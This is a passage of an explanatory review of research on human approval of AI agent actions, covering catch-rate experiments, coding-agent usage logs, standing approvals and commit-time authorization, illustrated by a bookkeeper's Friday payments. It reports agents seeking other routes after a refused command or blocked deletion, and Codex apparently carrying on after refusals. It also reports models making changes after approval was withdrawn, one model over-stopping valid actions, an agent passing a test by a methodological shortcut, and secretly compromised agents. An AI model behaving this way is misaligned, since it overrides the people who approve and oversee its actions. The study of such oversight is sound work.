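People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and completed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The group with the model's help blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. The group that used rules to set limits in advance blocked only about 40%.

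The rules failed mostly because people put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-information action in the simulated day was excessive, so "never" would have been the right rule for that category, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

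Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's experiment cannot test that explanation, and people in all three groups reported feeling in control. Yan also extended recruitment and added people to the rules group without random assignment, to bring it closer in size to the others. However, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was larger among the people randomly assigned at the start, at 25 percentage points.

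Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but a reasonable person might welcome it. Excluding the call would raise that group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. For actions like the call, the catch rate partly measures whether people agree with the researcher about which actions go too far.

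Yan's result points to a risk for the bookkeeper when she sets up her Friday payments. If the agent has to ask her before paying a new account number, she still has to decide on Friday and may approve the payment anyway. A rule that blocks payments to new account numbers would make that decision in advance.

### People busy with something else

In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, people had little to do except supervise. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did other work, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

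With only a warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something, and 2.7% correctly described the attack. A reminder beside every response raised the share who noticed to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25.0%. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups. People with technical expertise did no better than others.

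The alerts worked best where checking was easy. An interruption can get people's attention, but they still have to find the problem. Among people judging the answer to a web search, the share who noticed the problem rose from 9.8% with the opening warning to 50% with the interrupting alert. Among people comparing travel options, where the agent had inflated a price, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

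The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had more reason to check, because they were responsible for the result. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but people found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

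After the third task, the researchers showed people how their first solutions had done. People fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise. Seeing a failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible error and the hidden defect. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, an invoice agent's mistake might make the bookkeeper check only the next invoice carefully.

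A well-timed prompt can still focus attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden terms. They almost always examined the agent's action when it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. At other times, they tended to accept its choices unless something unexpected happened. They avoided ten of the 16 types of manipulation more often than people who used the sites themselves, and two less often, but reported noticing fewer. Many stopped the task when the agent did something odd. Cautious reviewers can therefore prevent harm without understanding it, but they will also stop some harmless work.

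### Why the catch rates differ

The table compares the measured catch rates. The rate from Li and colleagues is how often people noticed something unusual, which is easier than rejecting an action.

| Study | Main task | Share with something wrong | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, opening warning only | Other work with an agent | Every task | 8.6% (noticed) | No harmless tasks |
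| Anthropic | Coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Programming with an agent | Hidden defects in a third of tasks | 39% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Reviewing requests | Half | 45% | 8.3% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | Reviewing finished answers | Half | 54% | 8% with the original display, 0% with the new one |
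| Yan, every action | Supervising an agent | 7 of 18 actions | 60% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | Reviewing requests | Half | 76% | 14.2% |

The clearest difference is between people whose task was to review and people who had something else to finish. Reviewers caught at least 45%, and everyone else caught less than 40%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, more than nine in ten people who had only the opening warning missed the harm, even though the agent misled people in every task.

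A person with other work may also expect to check the result later. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards and made watching it live optional. Reviewing afterwards is a sensible way to save time on unreleased code, but not on payments.

Approvers' miss rate also depends on how common harmful requests are. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students searched images of white blood cells for cancerous ones. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although the researchers had told them how common such cells were. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. At 10%, a majority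 vote among seven students missed slightly more, because most of the voters tended to make the same mistake. A company that adds approvers should therefore let any one of them stop the action, and accept more false rejections.

The rarity of harmful requests could explain much of the difference between Anthropic's result and the plain prompt's result in Hossain and colleagues' study. By the rough adjustment in the previous section, people shown the plain prompt would catch about 14% of harmful requests if only 1% of requests were harmful, almost exactly the rate Anthropic's testers achieved. The match is probably partly luck, because the testers were also busy coding and saw more obviously dangerous commands.

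Once harmful requests are common, making them a larger share of the prompts may not help people catch more of them. In Yan's experiment, the model's filtering raised the share of prompts that were for excessive actions from 39% to 70%, but people caught no more of these actions. People spent only about two minutes making decisions for the whole day, so the experiment could not show whether filtering prevents fatigue over weeks of use.

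Hossain and colleagues' study gives the best evidence on how the prompt's content affects reviewers, because the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% while the mix of requests and the reviewing task stayed the same. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read a summary of the actual call, though this is not evidence about people. But more detail would probably have done little for Anthropic's testers, who had the dangerous command in front of them and needed a reason to read it.

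None of these experiments tested the bookkeeper's combination of conditions on Friday: reviewing is her main task for those few minutes and the money belongs to her firm, but almost every invoice is genuine. Her catch rate is probably between the testers' 13.6% and the 76% that people reached with the ledger when half of the requests were harmful. The earlier calculation put the break-even catch rate for $5,000 invoices at 22%, which is within that range, so she can't determine from these experiments whether reading all twenty is worth the time.

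## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that make coding agents can log each approval request and the user's answer. These records come from people working on their own projects, who have more to lose than most participants in experiments. But nobody has sorted the logged requests into harmful and harmless ones, so the records show how often users approved requests, but not how often they caught harmful ones. The records also come mostly from programmers who were at the keyboard when the agent asked, whereas a scheduled agent often runs with nobody there.

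### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. The company has not explained the increase. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, and people who dislike prompts may have turned them off, so they are no longer counted.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are clicking by reflex. The rate alone can't show this. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, users who reject 3% turn down at least 29 harmless requests in every 1,000, for reasons such as a wrong file or a clumsy method. Noticing those problems takes some reading. But many users could still be careless, because the overall rate would also be 97% if 70% of prompts went to people who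 approve everything and 30% went to people who reject one in ten.

Automated reviewers approve an even larger share of requests. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex approved 99% of the requests it received in the company's internal use, a rate that boredom cannot explain. Trębacz and colleagues also ran it on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI employees had already approved, and it agreed with 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% could be false alarms or dangers that the employees missed.

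Surveys give more direct evidence of careless approval, though they depend on people describing themselves accurately. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as other developers (61% and 67%). They may review code carefully because they will have to maintain it, but a command can do damage that never appears in the code.

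Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often gave approval without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

People say they review requests selectively. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who skims routine requests and reads deletion requests carefully could approve 97% of requests and still catch many of the harmful ones. Rejection rates by type of command would help test this, but Anthropic has not published them.

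Quick approval may also be reasonable when mistakes are easy to fix. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions where a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the result was wasted effort or lost trust, with no irreversible damage. That still leaves about 1,500 more serious episodes, and the count excludes harm the developer didn't notice or mention. The severity figures are rough, since the model matched experts' ratings only 64% of the time. Still, for most programming, it is probably reasonable for a developer to approve quickly and fix problems later, though the bookkeeper cannot fix a payment to a fraudster in the same way.

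### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. This may well be true, since plans are rarer than prompts and use ordinary language, while a prompt may show a shell command in the middle of other work.

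But a plan also covers more than a single action does. If a plan leads to 16 actions and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, she would object to at least one of them 39% of the time. That matches the rejection rate for plans, even though she is no stricter about them. Actions in a real plan are not independent, and nobody has published how many a typical plan contains, so this example shows only that the size of plans could account for much of the gap.

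Taste could also explain some of it, since a developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes, and in 44% of those the developer had left an important gap in the request. A plan is often the first place where the developer can see such a misunderstanding or how the agent filled the gap.

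Rejecting a plan also achieves more than rejecting a prompt, because it refuses the whole approach. An agent that is refused a single command may look for another way to do the same thing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals.

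The choice of unit causes a similar problem in public logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%. The second figure is not directly comparable with rejecting 3% of prompts, because the agent made about nine tool calls for each user message. If users objected to one call in each turn where they pushed back, they would be objecting to about 5% of calls.

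The 39% is therefore not a catch rate, and nobody seems to have measured one by planting harmful plans. A plan could still suit the bookkeeper, because each Friday the agent could show her a single list of twenty payments with a total, and she might notice a supplier who should not be there. However, a forged account number would look as ordinary in the list as in a separate prompt. The plan would also limit the agent only if software blocked any payment not on it.

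### Standing approvals in settings files

Many users have set their agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow any shell command (5%), and others allow any command in a programming language such as Python (43%), which permits nearly as much.

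Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly full permission. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half did.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this includes people who did it once for something harmless. The share of interactive sessions that began with prompts off, 25%, is a better measure of work without approval gates.

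OpenAI found similar habits among its own employees. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a sizable minority let Codex run every command that begins with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no approvals and no sandbox. These employees work for the company that makes Codex, so they probably understood what such rules permit. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with constant approval requests.

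Standing approvals make the 97% figure somewhat more concerning. They remove routine requests from the count, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average and users should reject more of them, but the rejection rate fell. This could be because the agent improved a lot or because users reviewed requests less carefully.

The records don't show how old these rules are or whether users ever delete them. This matters for recurring tasks, which may keep using a rule that the user saved to finish a different job.

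### Serious harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared real sessions in which users approved actions manually with those in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead, to see how harm differed. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to local files, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

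Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomized. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who worked on live databases may have kept manual approval because they had more to lose. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The bias could also favor manual approval, since people who trusted auto mode may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks.

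The flagging could also distort the result. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 263 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Both groups would then contain about six sessions with serious harm, and the two modes would be equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems flagged some sessions because the classifier had blocked a dangerous attempt, since those sessions would often contain no actual harm.

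A model also did the grading, and Anthropic reports no check against human graders. The 64% accuracy in Tang and colleagues' study suggests that judging severity is hard, although they used a different model and scale. Random errors would make the difference between the modes less clear. But if the grader's input showed that a classifier had been used, this may have influenced its grades.

Even if the gap is real, it may not measure how well people review. Many users in manual mode had saved rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. In some of the harmful manual sessions, the user may not have been asked to approve anything. If so, the result reflects the danger of standing approvals more than poor human review.

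The comparison agrees with the experiment on paid testers, where the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The comparison is fair evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people use it in practice, but it only weakly supports the claim that switching would cut serious harm by more than half. Randomly assigning new users a default mode would give a much better estimate of the effect.

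OpenAI has not published an equivalent comparison for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with the automated reviewer stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many of those actions people would have stopped.

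### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that as people get used to an agent, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

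Interruptions rose partly because users who have turned prompts off can no longer stop an action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt. Most interruptions may also have little to do with safety. Anthropic lists five reasons for them, and none is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

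The experienced users may also have been more willing from the start to let the agent run, since they were heavy users. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation. The most common purpose, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

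Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from companies that build their own agents on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

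Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The records show that many people stop approving each step when they can. But the study did not compare how much harm occurred with step-by-step approval and with watching the agent, so it doesn't establish that watching works as well.

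Watching an agent also requires someone to be present and have time to react. It suits programming, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version, and Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. If the invoice agent runs while the bookkeeper is at lunch, she cannot interrupt it. Even if she is watching, a single payment may take less than a second, which is too little time to stop it.

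### Wrong results from harmless steps

An agent can also go wrong without taking any action a reviewer would refuse. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology lab where biologists and computer scientists were testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

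Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

Reading a data file and calculating an average are harmless actions. A reviewer could have read and approved every command in the fly task without learning about the missing flies, unless she knew the proper method and checked whether the agent had used it. The approval rate can therefore be 100% even when the reviewer reads carefully and the result is bad.

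Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. They say companies tend to add a confirmation prompt because this is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. Recording more doesn't solve the problem alone. In an example they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading all the messages would take about half an hour.

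The laboratory also had trouble deciding how much to tell an agent in advance. With short instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method itself and did slightly worse. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and the researchers worried that writing them meant doing the agent's intellectual work themselves. Someone who sets up a recurring task has the same difficulty, because on every run the agent decides whatever she left out.

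Passi and Singh watched researchers who were running tests and inspecting them afterwards, and did not count approvals. Their cases show how step-by-step approval can miss a failure, but do not measure how often this happens.

### The dispute over repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve agent actions start well but soon do the job poorly. He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually miss a real emergency. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (June 2026) reports these comments, which he made to the technology news site The Register.

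Brandwine relies on experience and analogy, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. There is no record of how often the same users stop harmful actions as they go from their first prompt to their thousandth.

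Amazon instead relies on what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs show which employee it was acting for, and whoever deployed it is responsible if it causes an outage. Amazon also uses software to block some destructive actions and limit each agent's permissions to the task. Brandwine says blocking an action is often not enough, because an agent that cannot delete a database may look for another way to get rid of it. Explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt a live service has worked much better.

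People who want to keep humans in the decision can accept that attention fades and still reject this remedy. If nurses ignore alarms because most are false, a hospital should reduce the false alarms and keep the nurses. Passi and Singh likewise call for deliberate friction at carefully chosen points, and for organizations to give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop an agent. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's sample suggests, requiring approval for those alone would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, which a person might be able to read properly.

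Accountability also comes too late for some kinds of harm. Knowing who deployed the invoice agent would not recover a payment to a fraudster. Holding that person accountable could also be unfair. Passi and Singh warn of "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. An employee who answers for an agent whose actions she never saw could easily become one. The same criticism applies to a reviewer who has an approval button but no useful information. The Next Web reports that IBM has called the use of humans in the loop "liability laundering" for a similar reason.

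I find the case for a few well-chosen gates stronger than the case for none, and Amazon seems to have acted on it.

According to Wharton business school, Amazon added senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after an outage involving advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Reviewing one proposed change is very different from answering approval prompts all day, so Amazon can require the reviews and distrust the prompts without contradiction.

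Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although auto mode matched or beat manual approval on every measure the company tested. In an earlier post, Anthropic said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This is consistent with its other results if careful reviewers are much better than average ones, but nobody has measured the difference.

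In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Sixty-five respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Yet they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

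## Software audits of approvals that no longer fit the action

A deferred action can go wrong even if the person answered the approval request correctly. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a supplier payment on Monday and the agent sends it on Friday. She might withdraw her approval on Wednesday without the change reaching the agent. The supplier might close the approved account while her approval still stands. Or the approval may never have covered Friday's payment, for example because the screen showed her one invoice and the agent paid two.

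Each failure needs a different remedy. To catch a withdrawn approval, the software has to check whether the approval still stands. To catch a changed fact, it needs a record of the facts the approver relied on. If the approval never covered the payment, paying immediately would have been just as wrong.

An approval can lapse even if nobody withdraws it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is authorized and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, so the order may now be too large even though the agent and the firm's written policy have not changed. In Shajari's design, a version number goes up whenever the agent's limits change, and each authorization carries the number that was current when it was issued. If the order carries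 number 41 and the current number is 42, the system rejects the order and the agent has to apply again. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

### Seventeen flaws in three products

Santos-Grueiro, in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (July 2026, revised November 2026), looked for such failures in security advisories, the public notices in which software makers describe a flaw and its fix. An advisory counted if it named a software version that fixed the flaw, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered. Cases with forged or missing approvals did not count.

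Seventeen advisories qualified, covering the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. Typically, someone approved a file or setting, its contents changed, and the product used the new version under the old approval. In one of the five, the operator tightened its policy while an action waited in a queue, which is close to withdrawing an approval.

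In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command in a different place or with details that the screen left out. In several of these, the software had saved a standing approval in a broader form than the person had agreed to.

Asking for approval more often would probably not have prevented most of these twelve cases, since a new approval would have had the same gap. In seven cases, the makers fixed the problem by showing the person more or saving a more precise record of the decision.

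The seventeen cases show that the flaws existed in real products, but not how often they caused trouble. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how closely people have examined it. Santos-Grueiro set aside four advisories as open to dispute and decided how to classify the rest. A language model applying the same rules to 21 candidates matched Santos-Grueiro's decisions on whether to include them in 18 cases.

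Two widely used developer tools, LangChain's approval function and the coding-agent software OpenHands, do not recheck the approval policy or outside facts when the action runs. A developer who uses either one to hold a payment from Monday to Friday would have to add that check.

### Checking at the moment of the effect

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which requires the software to find one complete justification for the exact action at the moment it commits the change (makes it permanent). The justification has up to five parts, depending on the policy. The table applies them to the Friday payment.

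| Part | What must be true as the payment leaves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The bookkeeper's approval still stands | She withdrew it on Wednesday |
| Current premises | The facts she relied on still hold | The supplier has closed the account |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The warehouse has not confirmed the delivery |
| Match to the exact action | The supplier, account and amount match her approval | The agent is sending $5,000 instead of $500 |
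| Permitted path | This run of the agent may still make the payment | She stopped this run and started another |

The check and the payment must also happen as one indivisible step. If the software checks at 9:00:00 and pays at 9:00:01, she could withdraw her approval in between. Databases can prevent this by locking the relevant records until the change is complete.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, traces the idea of rechecking approvals before execution to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a system should check every access to something it protects. Shu tested a similar design on 10,302 actions proposed by agents, of which 4,403 became invalid between approval and execution. A check at approval time alone let all 4,403 through. A final check only that the action was unchanged let through 61% of them, and a final check of only the permission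 let through 39%. Checking both stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

Those changes were of kinds that Shu's software could detect. It let through 25% of a broader set of 2,560 attacks from another research team, because some depended on facts it did not record. Shu's version of Santos-Grueiro's method let through 44.5% of the same attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and a different final check. The objection is fair, but it also means the method protects people only as well as the policy someone writes for it. If nobody lists "the warehouse has confirmed the delivery" as a condition, the payment goes out without that confirmation.

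### Two partial approvals do not make a whole one

The justification has to come from a single approval, and Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. Suppose an agent wants to change ticket 42, which was at version 7 until someone edited it and is now at version 8. Approval 3 allowed the change at version 7, and nobody has withdrawn it. Approval 4 allowed the change at version 8, but its owner has withdrawn it.

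A program that checks conditions one at a time could wrongly allow the change to version 8. It would find a live approval, approval 3, and evidence that matches the current version of the ticket, which came with approval 4. But nobody is currently willing to allow the change, because the person who gave approval 3 never saw version 8, and the person who gave approval 4 saw it and changed their mind.

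The same mistake could happen at the bookkeeper's firm. Suppose she approves a payment to a supplier's current account. The supplier then sends new bank details, and the firm's owner approves a payment to the new account but withdraws his approval after a worrying phone call. If the software combines her approval, which still stands, with the account number from his, it pays the new account even though he has just rejected it.

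Commit-time authorization avoids this by testing each approval as a whole. Approval 3 fails because its version is out of date, and approval 4 fails because it is no longer live. If the owner of approval 4 had left it in place, the change could have gone ahead on that approval alone, despite the outdated approval 3. When Santos-Grueiro removed the part of the program that keeps approvals separate, the program accepted a mixed justification in a test. None of the seventeen advisories involved this mistake, so it may be rare in practice.

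### What five models did after an approval changed

A check at the end would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing records on test services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the service's owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent got no signal, got a notice with the result of its preparatory step, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

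The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized change when nothing blocked it. Each figure is out of 36 runs except Fable's, because Anthropic's service refused some of its requests as possible cybersecurity work.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
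| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Some of the violations in the first column were unavoidable. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so any agent that finished the job would have broken the rule. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by reading the record again, but GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 and Gemma in 13.

Notifying the models worked much better than giving them a status tool to check. GPT used the tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. The browser users similarly almost never clicked "Help me understand". A notice also has to arrive before the agent acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

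Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, models were given the result of a validity check and had to proceed or stop without checking again. GPT stopped 211 of 215 invalid actions (98%) but also all 54 valid ones, so its decisions barely differed between the two groups. Sonnet stopped every invalid action and 32 of the 54 valid ones. The test was artificial, since an agent in real use could usually check again.

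Ordinary measures of success can miss actions that are no longer approved. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from a standard set of agent tests and withdrew permission just before the agent changed the customer's record. Every model except Qwen made the unauthorized change in all three tasks, and the official scoring program gave full marks each time because it checked only the final state of the database.

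### What the protected service refused

With commit-time authorization, no unauthorized change went through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The more informative results are that the service refused no valid changes in these tests and that the agents could often still finish the job properly.

In one set of tests, three services each received four authorized and four unauthorized requests. A simpler recheck of the record just before the change let through nine of the twelve unauthorized requests, including all three in which the approval or record changed after the recheck. Services protected by Santos-Grueiro's program refused all twelve and accepted all twelve authorized requests. Services that made the complete check without the program did equally well, so the benefit comes from what the software checks and when.

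In another test, the models chose their own tools through LangChain. They attempted 131 changes, and the protected service accepted the 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. In one case, all five models bundled two changes to the same ticket, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which made the approval for the second stale. Without the protected service, LangChain carried out both changes.

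If the bookkeeper's approval depended on the firm's exact bank balance, the first of twenty payments would invalidate her approval of the other nineteen. It would be better to require only that the balance be large enough to cover the payment. Conditions that are too strict cause false rejections, each of which sends the person another request.

Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix two software bugs and publish the result. With no check on the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live version in all 12 runs in which the owner had silently withdrawn permission. The code passed its tests every time, so inspecting only the product would not have revealed the problem. When the service checked the approval after the same silent withdrawal, it blocked all 12 attempts. The agents then published to a separately approved test version in 11 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped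 in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

Santos-Grueiro's program added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than a millisecond on average to a whole process that took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. These delays are relative to a plainer program that made the same checks, so the total time spent checking is somewhat higher. Even 57 milliseconds is far less than a person takes to answer a prompt.

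If one company records the approval and another moves the money, neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived, single-use pass for the exact action. But if the bookkeeper withdraws her approval one second after the system issues a ten-second pass, the payment can still go out during the remaining nine seconds. The system should therefore issue the pass for a Friday payment on Friday, just before the money moves.

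### Approvals that expire while people decide

Rechecking adds milliseconds and, more seriously, can throw away a decision that someone has already made. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. An agent's request to spend the last credit goes to a manager, and another agent spends that credit while she decides. If the system treats her approval as final, the team spends 11 credits, but if it checks again, it refuses a purchase she has just approved and someone has to resolve the conflict.

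In a crowded simulation with a one-second wait for approval, rechecking alone invalidated every pending approval. Setting the money aside when the request went to the manager preserved all of them, but other requests for the same money then had to wait or fail. A one-second hold is harmless, but money set aside from Monday to Friday is unavailable for four days, even if the manager rejects the request.

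Peng also ran a simulated purchasing office with scripted agents and no language model. One existing control system, Omnigent, created about 21 approvals per run, and the grounds for about 19 of them no longer held by the time of the purchase. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, this happened to about 3 of 14 approvals per run. Peng chose how to connect both systems to the database and deliberately made the budgets tight, so these numbers are not failure rates for ordinary offices. But the simulation shows that a system can record a person's approval correctly and still act on it too late.

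Reserving something in advance works for money, stock or seats, but not for a supplier's honesty or the bookkeeper's opinion of it. If either of those changes, somebody has to ask the bookkeeper again.

### How often to ask again

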